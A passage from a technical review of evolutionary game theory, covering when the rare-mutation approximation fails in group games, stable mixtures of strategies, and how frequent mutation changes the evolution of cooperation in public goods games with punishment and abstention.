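If a game is additive, the two-strategy contests determine every mixed-group payoff. Each $j$-player adds a fixed amount, $b_{ij}$ in the notation of Wang and colleagues, to an $i$-player's payoff, so $b_{ij}$ can be calculated from the payoff of a single $i$-player among $j$-players. An $i$-player's payoff in any other group is the average of its payoffs in these groups, weighted by the number of co-players using each strategy. With five players and four strategies, 16 numbers determine all 140 payoffs. If the game with A, B and C were additive, C's payoff beside an A and a B would be 1, halfway between its 2 beside two As and its 0 beside two Bs, but it is actually 12.

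The compulsory game with peer-punishers who fine only defectors is additive, like the linear public goods game. For example, a punisher earns −0.4 from its own contribution, plus 0.6 for each co-player who contributes and minus 0.3 for each defector. With second-order punishment, the game is no longer additive, because a punisher's fine on a cooperator depends on whether a third player defects.

Even in an additive group game, the ranking of strategies can depend on the mutation rate. Such a game is equivalent to a set of two-player games, so the formula of Antal and colleagues applies to it, using only payoffs from two-strategy contests. In the compulsory game without second-order punishment, $L$ is 0.67 for punishers, −0.27 for cooperators and −0.40 for defectors, and $H$ is 0.04, 0.44 and −0.49, respectively. Under weak selection, punishers are therefore the most common strategy up to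 $\nu = 2.33$, and cooperators are the most common above it.

*Structure coefficients and strategy selection in multiplayer games* introduces an intermediate case, reducible games, which break down into interactions between fewer players. For instance, if a five-player game with three strategies breaks down into three-player games, one additional number per strategy determines all 18 mixed-group payoffs.

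Many models that are not additive still derive all their payoffs from a few parameters. In the game with loners, the same $r$, $c$ and $\sigma$ determine the payoffs on the edges of the triangle and in its interior, so changing the 1.25 also changes the two-strategy contests. Leaving out the mixed-group payoffs is riskier if a rule applies only in mixed groups, as second-order punishment by peer-punishers does. The rule can then have no influence on the model's results, and comparing the results with and without it will make it look unimportant.

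Payoffs in groups containing three or more strategies affect evolution only while the population contains at least three strategies, no matter how large those payoffs are. Three strategies are present together if mutations are frequent or if two strategies coexist long enough for a third to appear.

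## How rare must mutations be, and what if two strategies coexist?

The rare-mutation method is exact only as the mutation rate approaches zero. At any positive rate, its accuracy depends on how long a contest between two strategies lasts. Most contests end quickly, but if the two strategies can coexist, a contest may outlast any realistic interval between mutations. The embedded chain then assigns nearly all the time to uniform states that the population rarely visits.

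### Measuring the error

*How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale, Wang and Traulsen, 2012) compares the embedded chain with the exact long-run distribution for two strategies, A and B, under the Fermi rule. Its mutation rate $\mu$ is the probability that an individual switches to the other strategy at an update. This is half of $u$, because an individual that picks one of the two strategies at random keeps its current strategy half the time.

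Let $\psi_j(\mu)$ be the share of time in which the population has $j$ A-players. Since the number of A-players changes by at most one per update, steps from $j-1$ to $j$ must in the long run be as frequent as steps back. This determines the whole distribution:

$$\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_0} = \frac{T_0^+}{T_j^-}\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}\frac{T_i^+}{T_i^-}.$$

The embedded chain corresponds to $\psi(0)$, which has weight only at $j = 0$ and $j = N$. The error is the total variation distance between the two distributions,

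$$d_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=0}^{N}\left|\psi_j(\mu) - \psi_j(0)\right|,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Because the chain allots no time to mixed populations, the distance is at least as large as the share of time that the population is actually mixed.

For small $\mu$, each $\psi_j(\mu)$ is approximately $\psi_j(0) + \mu\,\psi_j'(0)$, and two quantities determine all the derivatives:

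$$C_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{T_k^-}\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{T_i^+}{T_i^-}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{d}{d\mu}\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{T_i^+}{T_i^-},$$

both evaluated at $\mu = 0$. The product $\mu C_1$ is the time the population spends mixed, relative to the time it spends in the all-B state. $C_2$ measures how mutation shifts the balance between the two uniform states. The error is then at most $(|C_1 + C_2| + C_1)\,\mu$.

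Without selection, $C_2$ is zero and $C_1 = 4N(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1})$, which grows like $4N\ln N$. A neutral population of 100 is therefore mixed for about $1{,}035\,\mu$ of the time, as long as this fraction is small. To keep it below 1%, $\mu$ must be below about 1 in 100,000.

### The two bounds

The theorem gives one bound on the mutation rate for games in which the strategies cannot stably coexist and another for games in which they can. Two strategies in a two-player game coexist if each is the best reply to the other, so that each earns more than the other when it is rare.

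- If they cannot coexist, a mutation rate below a number of order $1/(N\ln N)$ is sufficient for a good approximation.
- If they can, a mutation rate below a number of order $e^{-N}/\sqrt{N}$ is necessary.

For a population of 100, these are about 0.002 and about 4 in $10^{45}$.

The difference comes from the product in $C_1$, which grows with every state in which selection favours A. In a coexistence game, these are all the states from a single A-player up to the stable mixture. The population can leave the mixture only through a long run of chance steps against selection, and the run must be longer in a larger population. In the other games, one strategy disappears after a time of order $N\ln N$, so mutations only have to be further apart than that.

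Neither number can be used directly as a threshold. At $\mu = 0.002$, the first-order formula for a neutral population of 100 gives a distance of about 2, which is impossible, so the approximation has broken down. Keeping the error to 1% requires a rate about 200 times lower. Researchers had earlier used the rule of thumb that $\mu N^2$ should be much smaller than 1, which for 100 individuals means a rate well below 1 in 10,000.

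The figure of 4 in $10^{45}$ is too strict for most games, because it leaves out the constants in the exponent. The proof sets $\beta = 1$ and treats payoffs as of order one. If a single mutant of either strategy earns 1 more than the residents, the exponent is $\beta N/4$ instead of $N$. For $N = 100$ and $\beta = 1$, the mixture then lasts longer by a factor of about $e^{25}$, or $7\times10^{10}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is only $e^{2.5}$, or 12. If selection is so weak that $\beta N$ is about 1, the bound of order $1/(N\ln N)$ holds for all games, including those with coexistence.

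The theorem also holds for the Moran process and for other imitation rules in which the probability of imitation rises smoothly with the payoff difference. But the proof covers only two strategies in two-player games. For more than two strategies, Wu and his co-authors "optimistically speculate" that the result still holds if no mixture of any of the strategies is stable. The inequality with $C_1$ and $C_2$ applies more generally, to any process that changes one individual at a time, so one can compute it for a group game with two strategies.

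The total variation distance is also a strict measure. Under the Fermi rule with $u = 0.001$, a neutral population of 100 is mixed about 40% of the time. Yet when Wang, Liu and colleagues simulated public goods games with different returns at this mutation rate, their results agreed with the predictions for rare mutations, because the predicted average share of a strategy can be right even when the population is often mixed. In a coexistence game, the predicted average share is wrong as well.

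### Why group games are more exposed

A group game can have several mixtures in which all strategies earn the same, whereas a two-player game has at most one. Not all such mixtures are stable. According to Gokhale and Traulsen, a game with two strategies has at most $d/2$ stable mixtures if the group size $d$ is even and $(d-1)/2$ if it is odd, so a five-player game can have two.

Adding players to a game can change conclusions about diversity. Gokhale and Traulsen mention three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*: one produces a toxin, one resists it and one is sensitive to it. Biologists have modelled the strains as playing a two-player game, which allows only one mixture of all three. If more than two bacteria interact at a time, several mixtures could be possible.

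In two-player games, two strategies coexist only if each can invade the other, which is easy to check. This test fails in larger groups because the payoff difference between the strategies can change sign more than once. In the four-player game from the second section, neither strategy can invade the other while rare, but both earn the same payoff at three mixtures, at about 7%, 50% and 93%, and the one at 50% is stable.

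Thresholds can have the same effect in a public goods game. If the pot pays out only when at least three of five players contribute, and the multiplier is raised from 3 to 4.5, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 when fewer than two others contribute, raises it by 1.7 when exactly two do, and lowers it by 0.1 when more do. In a large population, cooperators then earn more than defectors when their share is between about 37% and 89%. Selection therefore returns the population to 89% cooperation after a small disturbance, although it works against a lone cooperator among defectors. The linear game with the same multiplier has no such mixture. Yet the embedded chain gives the same long-run shares for both games, because those shares depend only on the multiplier in a fully cooperative group.

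### The N-person snowdrift game

The snowdrift game is the standard model of cooperators and defectors who coexist. Several drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and clearing the road benefits all of them, but those who shovel have to share the work. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (2008) extended it from two players to groups, on the grounds that interactions among many individuals are common in biological and social systems. If $i$ of the $d$ players cooperate, each of them earns $b - c/i$, and each defector earns $b$. If nobody cooperates, everyone earns nothing. For $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and groups of five, the payoffs are:

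| Cooperators among the other four players | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2 | −0.20 |

A player should shovel only if nobody else does. If $x$ is the share of cooperators in a large population, both strategies earn the same when

$$b(1-x)^{d-1} = \frac{c}{dx}\left[1 - (1-x)^d\right].$$

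The left side is what a cooperator gains by being the only one, and the right side is the average share of the work. The game has one such mixture, which is the only stable rest point of the replicator equation whenever $b > c > 0$, according to *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024). With the payoffs above, cooperators make up 67% of the mixture when people play in pairs and 26% when they play in groups of five. In large groups, the share of cooperators falls in proportion to $1/d$, so their average number per group approaches about 1.26. Players in groups of five each earn about 1.4 at this mixture, but would earn 1.8 if everyone cooperated.

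In a population of 100, the mixture has about 25 cooperators. The table below uses $C_1$ to compare this game with the linear public goods game ($r = 3$, $c = 1$), also in groups of five. The third column is valid only while the resulting share is small.

| Game | Selection intensity β | Share of time in mixed populations | Mutation rate μ that keeps it at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 1,035 μ | 1 in 100,000 |
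| Public goods | 0.1 | 715 μ | 1 in 70,000 |
| Public goods | 1 | 270 μ | 1 in 27,000 |
| Snowdrift | 0.1 | 1,700 μ | 1 in 170,000 |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 2,900,000 μ | 1 in 290 million |

Stronger selection makes the approximation better in the public goods game, because defectors take over faster, but much worse in the snowdrift game. At $\beta = 0.1$, one snowdrift strategy replaces the other almost as quickly as in a neutral population, so the method can still be usable when two strategies can coexist.

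### How the chain goes wrong

In the snowdrift game with $\beta = 1$ and a mutation rate of $\mu = 0.0001$, which is 20 times lower than $1/(N\ln N)$, the population is mixed 99.7% of the time, with about 25% cooperators. The embedded chain instead predicts that everyone defects 99.94% of the time and everyone cooperates the remaining 0.06%.

Suppose everyone defects and a cooperator appears. It earns 1, while the defectors earn 0.08 on average. In the embedded chain, this mutant takes over with a probability of about 1 in 9,200 and otherwise dies out. But in 58% of cases the number of cooperators first rises to about 25, where the two strategies earn the same. The mixture then lasts about 5 million updates, or 50,000 per individual, until chance removes one of the strategies. The fixation probability is correct, but it doesn't measure this delay.

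With a third strategy available and $u = 0.0002$, about a thousand mutations occur during those 5 million updates, and a third of them introduce the new strategy. The chain models such a mutant as arising among 99 defectors or 99 cooperators, but it actually arises among 25 cooperators and 74 defectors. If it plays in groups of five, its four co-players include both types 69% of the time, so most of the payoffs that determine whether it spreads come from mixed groups.

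Suppose the mutant earns nothing if all its co-players use the same strategy, and $m$ if they include both cooperators and defectors. Since the residents earn about 1.39, the mutant spreads if $m$ is above 2 and otherwise disappears. The chain gives the same result for $m = 0$ and $m = 100$. In the previous section's examples, mixed-group payoffs had little effect on the ranking of strategies unless mutations were frequent. Here one mutation in 5,000 updates is enough, because cooperators and defectors still coexist when the mutant arrives.

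The chain can also give the wrong takeover probability for a mutant whose payoff does not depend on its group. In a population of defectors, who earn nothing, a loner with a fixed income of 0.5 earns more than everyone else, so in the chain a single loner takes over with a probability of about 39%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. In the mixture, everyone earns about 1.39, so the same loner has hardly any chance of taking over.

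### Adding stable mixtures to the chain

An obvious fix is to treat each stable mixture as an additional state of the chain. Vasconcelos (2016) describes how to do this in his doctoral thesis, *Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation*, in a chapter based on work with Fernando Santos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco that they published jointly in 2017. They call the result hierarchically embedded Markov chains. For two strategies, the calculation has three steps.

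1. Find the stable mixtures, where the probabilities of gaining and losing an A-player are equal and selection pushes the population back from both sides. Add them to the two uniform states.
2. Calculate the probability that the population jumps from each of these states to the next one up or down. A jump starts with one step in the right direction, after which the population must reach the next state before it returns. From state $a$ up to the next selected state $a'$, the probability is
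$$\rho_a^+ = T_a^+\left(1 + \sum_{j=a+1}^{a'-1}\prod_{k=a+1}^{j}\frac{T_k^-}{T_k^+}\right)^{-1}.$$
With no mixtures in between, this is the mutation rate times the usual fixation probability.
3. Solve the balance equations, and then correct for the fact that a population near a stable mixture fluctuates around it. Near the mixture, the distribution is approximately a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is its standard deviation as a share of the population, the weight of that state has to be multiplied by $N\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$.

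The transition probabilities include mutation throughout, whereas the original method uses mutation only to introduce the first mutant.

The worked example is a two-player snowdrift game in a population of 50 with $\beta = 10$. Cooperators earn 1 from each other and 0.7 from defectors, while defectors earn 1.3 from cooperators and nothing from each other. The stable mixture has 35 cooperators. The standard method predicts that everyone cooperates practically all the time, but at $\mu = 10^{-10}$, when each individual mutates about once in ten billion of its own updates, the exact distribution is concentrated around 35 cooperators. The standard method works well only when the mutation rate is about a thousand times lower still. When Vasconcelos added the mixture as a third state, the averages were close to the exact ones at all the mutation rates tested, which spanned many orders of magnitude.

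The correction for fluctuations is also accurate enough for group games. In the five-player snowdrift game with $\beta = 1$, the standard deviation is 6.7 individuals, so the correction multiplies the weight of the mixture by about 17. At $\mu = 10^{-6}$, the corrected chain puts the population in the mixture 73% of the time, compared with 75% from the exact sum.

The standard method needs less correction when two strategies cannot coexist. In a coordination game with the same population size, it worked well up to a mutation rate of about $1/N$. Above that rate, mutation keeps the population slightly away from the uniform states, and adding the two shifted states to the method made it work well again.

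With three strategies, the additional states can be mixtures of two strategies on the edges of the triangle or mixtures of all three in its interior. Vasconcelos tested both versions on a game with a stable mixture on one edge. The standard method was accurate only below a mutation rate of about $10^{-5}$, while both extensions gave accurate average shares over a much wider range. But the version with edge mixtures still moves the population only along the edges, so its averages can be accurate because of symmetry. If everyone picks strategies at random, this version places the population at the midpoints of the three edges when it is really near the centre of the triangle, but the average shares are one third in both cases.

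The edge version therefore only partly fixes the problem for group games. It includes the time that cooperators and defectors spend together, but omits what happens when a third strategy arrives, including the mixed-group payoffs. Accounting for these payoffs requires tracking populations with all three strategies, which is manageable. But for the 16 strategies of the signalling game studied by Pacheco and colleagues, tracking every mix is infeasible unless only a few mixes matter.

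### How long two or three strategies persist

The number of strategies that can be present at once depends on how quickly the population loses existing ones. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, worked this out for the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth $V$. A Hawk takes the resource from a Dove, two Doves share it, and two Hawks fight at a cost $C$ that is larger than $V$. Each animal's strategy is its probability of playing Hawk. Selection pushes the overall frequency of Hawk towards $V/C$. The population can have this frequency if, for example, every animal plays Hawk with probability $V/C$, or if some animals always play Hawk and the others never do.

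In a population of $K$ animals, the duration of a contest depends on the strategies involved:

- If both strategies play Hawk less often than $V/C$, or both play it more often, one of them disappears after a time proportional to $K$.
- If one plays Hawk less often and the other more often, they last for a time that grows exponentially with $K$.
- If there are three strategies, with at least one on each side of $V/C$, one of the two on the same side disappears after a time proportional to $K$. This leaves a long-lasting pair.

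If the time between mutations is much longer than $K$ but not exponentially long, the population contains at most three strategies at once and settles to one or two before the next mutant arises. A reduced chain for this regime would include pairs of strategies among its states. Nunn and colleagues suggest using their formulas to follow how one pair replaces another, without simulating every birth and death.

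Which strategies remain is partly a matter of chance, even in a very large population. Take $C = 2V$ and start with equal numbers of animals that always play Hawk, never play Hawk, and play Hawk half of the time. Selection keeps the overall frequency of Hawk near one half but does not strongly favour any of the three. According to the formula, the randomizing animals take over with a probability of about 51%; otherwise, the pure Hawks and Doves remain. This probability does not depend on $K$, and simulations with 2,000 animals matched the formula. This result resolves a disagreement between the classical prediction that randomizing animals should almost always win in large populations and earlier simulations in which they did not.

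A strategy that persists also affects which mutants succeed later. As long as all strategies play Hawk less often than $V/C$, selection moves them close to that value, and their typical distance from it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. If pure Hawks are also present, selection on the other strategies becomes so weak that their distance from $V/C$ no longer shrinks as $K$ grows. A chain that contains only uniform states omits this effect.

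In the Hawk-Dove game, one of three strategies disappears quickly because the mixtures in which all three earn the same form a line, and the population drifts along it until one strategy is lost. In other games, a mixture of three strategies can be stable. For example, if two players each earn 1 when they use different strategies and nothing when they use the same one, three strategies will settle at one third each and remain there for a time that grows exponentially with population size. In groups of three or more, the stability of such a mixture depends on the payoffs in groups that contain all three strategies, so one cannot tell from the two-strategy contests how long it will last.

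## What happens to cooperation in one-shot group games when mutations are frequent?

If mutations are frequent, the population is rarely uniform, and fixation probabilities no longer describe how it evolves. Researchers then either calculate how often each possible mix of strategies occurs or simulate the individuals one update at a time. Some conclusions of the rare-mutation method still hold under these approaches, but others do not, including that compulsory games with punishment end in defection.

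### Solving the full chain or simulating it

The full chain has one state for every composition of the population, while the embedded chain has one for every strategy. Since an update changes at most one individual, each composition leads directly to only a few others. With three strategies there are six possible switches, or nothing happens, so each row of the transition matrix has at most seven non-zero entries. For a population of 100, the sizes are:

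| Strategies | Compositions | Non-zero transition probabilities (at most) | Entries in the embedded chain's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,151 | 36,057 | 9 |
| 4 | 176,851 | 2.3 million | 16 |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 97 million | 25 |

Three strategies are easy to handle, but each further strategy multiplies the work. The work also grows with population size, and three strategies in a population of 1,000 already give 501,501 possible compositions.

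How a program does the calculation can matter as much as the size of the problem. In *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared exact formulas, transition matrices and simulations for two strategies. A full transition matrix needs memory proportional to the square of the population size. A solver that stores only the non-zero entries takes time proportional to the population size. They also found that a clumsy implementation of an exact formula can be slower than a well-designed simulation.

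Simulations work for any number of strategies, but they need many mutations to give a reliable average. A run of a billion updates at $u = 0.0001$ contains about 100,000 mutations. If there are four strategies and everyone is a punisher, a quarter of the mutants are cooperators, and one in 100 of these takes over by drift. Even if the population spent the whole run in this state, cooperators would replace punishers only about 250 times. Simulations are therefore least efficient when mutations are rare, which is when the embedded chain is most accurate.

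### Punishment without an exit

Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, simulated the public goods game with loners and punishers at mutation rates from 0.0001 to nearly 1. They call mutation "exploration" because people also try strategies they have not seen succeed. A population of 100 played in groups of five, with $r = 3$, $c = 1$, a loner's income of 1, and a fine of 1 that cost the punisher 0.3. Imitation was strong, and each average covers a billion updates.

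| Strategies | Most common when mutations are rare | Most common when mutations are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators, defectors | defectors | defectors |
| Cooperators, defectors, punishers | defectors | cooperators |
| Cooperators, defectors, loners, punishers | punishers | cooperators |

In the game with punishers but no loners, cooperators become the most common strategy at a mutation rate $u$ of about 0.2. When loners are added, the simulations approach the shares from the embedded chain as $u$ falls towards zero, so the chain is correct when mutations are rare. At high mutation rates, the option to abstain barely changes the outcome.

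To see why punishment works without loners, consider a large population in which a share $x_k$ uses strategy $k$. Let $W_k$ be the share of individuals who earn less than $k$-players, and $B_k$ the share who earn more. With strong imitation and $n$ strategies, the average change is

$$\dot{x}_k = u\left(\frac{1}{n} - x_k\right) + (1-u)\,x_k\,(W_k - B_k).$$

The first term is mutation, which pulls every share towards $1/n$. The second is imitation, through which strategy $k$ gains players from strategies that earn less and loses players to those that earn more. Even the least successful strategy keeps a share of at least $u/n$, because a fraction $u/n$ of updates produce it at random.

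In the compulsory game, a cooperator earns more than a defector if

$$-0.4 + 4x_P > 0,$$

where $x_P$ is the share of punishers. The 0.4 is the usual gain from defecting, and the $4x_P$ is the average fine from four co-players. Punishers therefore protect cooperators as soon as they make up more than 10% of the population. If $u$ is above 0.3, random choice alone supplies that many, so cooperators earn more than defectors whatever else happens. If mutations are rare, cooperators replace punishers by drift, and no punishers are left when a defector appears.

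Setting the average change to zero gives the mixture in which a large population settles:

| Mutation rate $u$ | Cooperators if nobody can punish | Cooperators, with punishers | Defectors, with punishers | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 58% | 18% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 39% | 28% | 32% |

At $u = 0.5$, cooperators earn 1.56, punishers 1.34 and defectors 1.00. Cooperators do best because they benefit from the fines without paying to impose them. The population averages 1.40, compared with 0.59 if nobody can punish. Traulsen and colleagues note that this agrees with behavioural experiments in which the people who punished most did not earn the highest payoffs.

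At a mutation rate of about 0.2, Traulsen and colleagues also find two stable mixtures, one near the defector corner of the triangle and one near the cooperator corner. Chance can move a finite population from one to the other. At 0.5, only the cooperative mixture remains.

This reversal does not depend on mixed-group payoffs, since the compulsory game is additive. The embedded chain gives the wrong result because it assumes that punishers have disappeared by the time defectors arrive.

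The size of the payoffs also matters when mutations are frequent. With rare mutations and strong imitation, only their order matters, so the embedded chain gives the same shares whether the fine is 1 or 0.5. With frequent mutations, if the fine is 0.5, punishers must exceed 20% of the population to protect cooperators. At $u = 0.5$, this smaller fine makes defectors the most common type, and the settled mixture has 58% defectors, 24% cooperators and 18% punishers.

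### How often people switch at random

Genetic mutations are rare enough in many populations for the embedded chain to apply, but people also experiment with different strategies. Traulsen and colleagues mention that about 20% of players cooperate in compulsory public goods games without punishment, although defecting earns more. The formula above gives this share at a mutation rate of about 0.35.

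Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured the rate more directly. They divided 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn into 25 groups of 16. Each student played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with each of four neighbours on a virtual 4 × 4 grid with opposite edges joined, and chose one action for all four games. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10. A defector earned €0.40 from a cooperator, who got nothing. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in the other ten they changed every round.

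In the groups with fixed neighbours, the students made 5,760 decisions to keep or change their action. At first, 38% of the decisions did not match the rule "copy the most successful neighbour, or stay as you are if you did best". This share fell by about 4% of its value per round, to roughly 15% by the last round.

The clearest evidence of random switching comes from students whose neighbours all made the same choice as they did, since these students had nobody different to copy. Cooperators switched to defection with probability 0.28 (45 cases) and defectors switched to cooperation with probability 0.25 (1,400 cases). A random choice between the two strategies changes a student's strategy only half the time, so these probabilities correspond to a $u$ of about 0.5.

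These rates are far above those at which the embedded chain is accurate. For two strategies that cannot coexist, the bound on the probability of switching is of order $1/(N\ln N)$, which is about 0.02 for 16 individuals and 0.002 for 100. The students' rate of 0.25 is about 11 times the bound for 16 individuals and 115 times the bound for 100. If the share of unexplained choices kept falling at the same pace, it would take about 74 rounds to reach the bound for 16 individuals.

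Random switching also removed the effect of the grid. In models, cooperators survive by forming clusters among fixed neighbours. In the experiment, however, cooperation started at 70% in both versions and declined similarly. Simulations in which players sometimes chose at random and otherwise copied their best neighbour reproduced this decline.

Some of these switches may not be random. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns €1.20 and can earn €1.60 by defecting, so the switch may be calculated. A defector surrounded by defectors loses €0.40 by cooperating, so the second figure is harder to explain by short-term gain. But since neighbours are fixed, these defectors may be trying to start cooperation.

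*The Future of Social Experimenting*, a 2010 comment, reports simulations of the same kind of game in which players who sometimes switched at random earned more on average over 25 rounds than players who never did. The students may have experimented so much because it raised their earnings, and people might explore less where it doesn't. The comment proposes experiments of at least 60 rounds or with different payoffs. But even a tenfold lower rate would exceed the bound for a population of 100. The students' experiment also used a two-player game with two actions, so it doesn't show how often people take up punishing or abstaining.

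### When the infinite-population equation fails instead

The embedded chain fails at high mutation rates, and one possible replacement is an equation for an infinite population, such as the one above. *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox, 2015) compares such an equation with the exact solution of the full chain. The population has ten players, each a cooperator, defector or punisher, who all play in a single game, so the full chain has only 66 states. Each punisher fines each defector 1.6 at a cost of 0.5, and the selection intensity is 1. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so the multiplier $r$ doesn't affect who copies whom.

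According to the equation, the population settles near full defection if mutations are rare. At intermediate mutation rates, a second stable mixture appears, made up mostly of cooperators, and the population approaches it from a large share of starting mixtures. At high rates, only this second mixture remains stable.

The exact solution agrees with the equation at high mutation rates. At low and intermediate rates, however, full defection is at least ten times more likely than any other state, even when most starting points in the equation lead to the cooperative mixture. The population is also more often made up entirely of punishers than entirely of cooperators, although the cooperative mixture in the equation contains more cooperators than punishers.

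The embedded chain gets both of these results right. Without the occasional errors that players make in this model, the fixation formula gives a lone punisher a 0.0017 chance of taking over from defectors, because punishers earn more than defectors only when there are at least three punishers in the group of ten. A lone cooperator's chance is 0.00008. The long-run shares are then about 98% for defectors, 2% for punishers and 0.3% for cooperators. In a population this small, strategies die out by chance before selection can produce a stable mixture, an effect the equation leaves out.

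Here too, defectors stop dominating as mutations become more frequent. Cooperators make up as much as half the population, and punishers and defectors make up the rest. As mutations become more frequent still, all three shares approach one third.

Contact between groups can have a similar effect to mutation. Kaiping and colleagues also simulated 20 such groups whose members occasionally copied someone from another group. When this copying was frequent enough, strategies that had died out in one group returned from another, and cooperators and punishers became more common. If the groups mixed too much, cooperation declined again.

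### Mutations that favour some strategies over others

Fudenberg and Imhof's example showed that the results for rare mutations depend on the relative rates of different mutations. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examined what this means for cooperation. With two strategies A and B, A is more common in the long run if

$$\mu_{B\to A}\,\rho_{B\to A} > \mu_{A\to B}\,\rho_{A\to B},$$

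where $\mu_{B\to A}$ is the probability that a B-player mutates into an A-player. A strategy with a disadvantage in the game can therefore still be more common if enough mutations lead to it. In the linear public goods game with 100 individuals and $\beta = 0.1$, defection is about 67 times as common as cooperation. If mutations to cooperation were 67 times as frequent as mutations to defection, the two would be equally common. With $\beta = 1$, the required ratio is about $10^{18}$, so unequal mutation matters much less when selection is strong.

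With more strategies, moderate differences can be enough. García and Traulsen applied this to the game with loners and punishers and assumed that loners are reluctant to join in, so that mutations away from abstaining are rarer than others by a factor $q$. Loners may be reluctant because living in groups requires several genetic changes, in a biological population, or because people avoid the risk of playing, in a human one.

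Under strong imitation, the factor $q$ multiplies every jump out of the loner state. The loners' balance equation becomes $q\lambda_L = \lambda_D$, and the punishers' becomes $\lambda_P/N = q\lambda_L/2 + \lambda_C/N$. Cooperators and defectors are still equally common, so $q\lambda_L$ equals $\lambda_C$, and the shares of cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers are in the proportions

$$1 : 1 : \frac{1}{q} : \left(\frac{N}{2}+1\right).$$

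For a population of 92, this gives:

| Factor $q$ | Punishers | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 17% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 32% | 67% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 4% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Loners still allow the population to escape defection, as they do with equal mutation rates. But punishers no longer dominate, because the population now stays in the loner state for a long time before anyone takes part again. Abstaining is more common than playing if $q$ is below $2/(N+6)$, or about 0.02 here. Larger populations are less sensitive to reluctance to take part, because drift takes longer to displace punishers.

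García and Traulsen also examined a version with 24 strategies, in which players contribute, defect or abstain, and separately decide whether to punish each of these three types. If a mutation can produce any of the other 23 strategies, the most common strategy is to contribute and punish defectors. If a mutation can change only one of the four decisions, each strategy has five possible mutants. Contributing and punishing defectors is then still among the three most common strategies, but the other two involve abstaining. One of them, abstaining and punishing nobody, is considerably more common than when any mutation is possible.

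García and Traulsen's patterns are plausible assumptions, not estimates from data. In the experiment with students, the two switching rates were similar (0.28 and 0.25), so there is no sign of a strong bias between cooperating and defecting. Nobody in that experiment could abstain or punish, so it did not test the reluctance of loners.

### Choosing between two public goods

Loners can refuse to play, and players who can choose between public goods may have another kind of exit. In *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation*, Salahshour (2021) modelled groups of ten in which each individual prefers one of two resources and either cooperates or defects in it, which gives four strategies. Contributions are multiplied by $r_1$ in the first resource and by $r_2$ in the second.

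The two-strategy contests form a cycle. Defectors replace cooperators who use the same resource. Cooperators who use the other resource then replace the defectors, because they share the returns only among themselves and each earn $r_2 - 1$ (or $r_1 - 1$), while defectors have nobody to exploit. Defectors then invade this second resource, and cooperators return to the first.

In simulations of 10,000 individuals with $r_1 = 4.4$, $r_2 = 2.8$ and a mutation rate of 0.001 per generation, cooperators and defectors follow one another in cycles. Mutations are not rare at this rate, since about ten individuals switch between cooperating and defecting in every generation and another ten switch resources. As the multipliers increase, the population goes through the same phases at this rate as at a rate of 0.00001: defection, then cycles, then stable, widespread cooperation. The higher mutation rate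 narrows the range of multipliers that produce cycles.

An exit therefore still keeps cooperation alive. The cycle is less general, because cooperators and defectors settle into a steady mixture when multipliers are high enough. Defectors also tend to gather at the better resource, which leaves the poorer one as a refuge for cooperators. As a result, cooperation is highest when the two resources are about equally good, and improving only the better one can reduce it.

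*Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions exhibits Red Queen and Black Queen dynamics in heterogeneous public goods* shows that, in a related model, such cycles occur under a wider range of conditions when the mutation rate is lower. Without mutation, the swings become longer and wider, and one strategy at a time nearly takes over the population before another replaces it. The dynamics increasingly resemble the jumps between uniform states in the embedded chain.

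### Two strategies at any mutation rate

Researchers still often assume rare mutations, as Wang and colleagues did in their 2026 study of varying returns. For the linear public goods game, *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) gives an exact result for any mutation rate. In its model, each player compares their current payoff with what they would earn by switching while everyone else stays the same, instead of imitating others. In the linear game this difference, $c(1 - r/d)$, does not depend on what the others do. In the long run, each player therefore cooperates with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and the $2^d$ possible states of the group need no further analysis.

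Let $\mu$ be the probability that a player mutates to cooperation, and also the probability that they mutate to defection. The long-run share of cooperation is

$$p_C = (1 - 2\mu)\,\Phi + \mu, \qquad \Phi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta c(1 - r/d)}}.$$

Cooperation therefore changes linearly with the share of random choices, from $\Phi$, its level without mutation, to one half. With $d = 5$, $r = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, cooperation is 1.8% without mutation, 11% if a fifth of choices are random and 26% if half are. The strong-imitation formula gives 29% in this last case, so how players learn makes little difference here.

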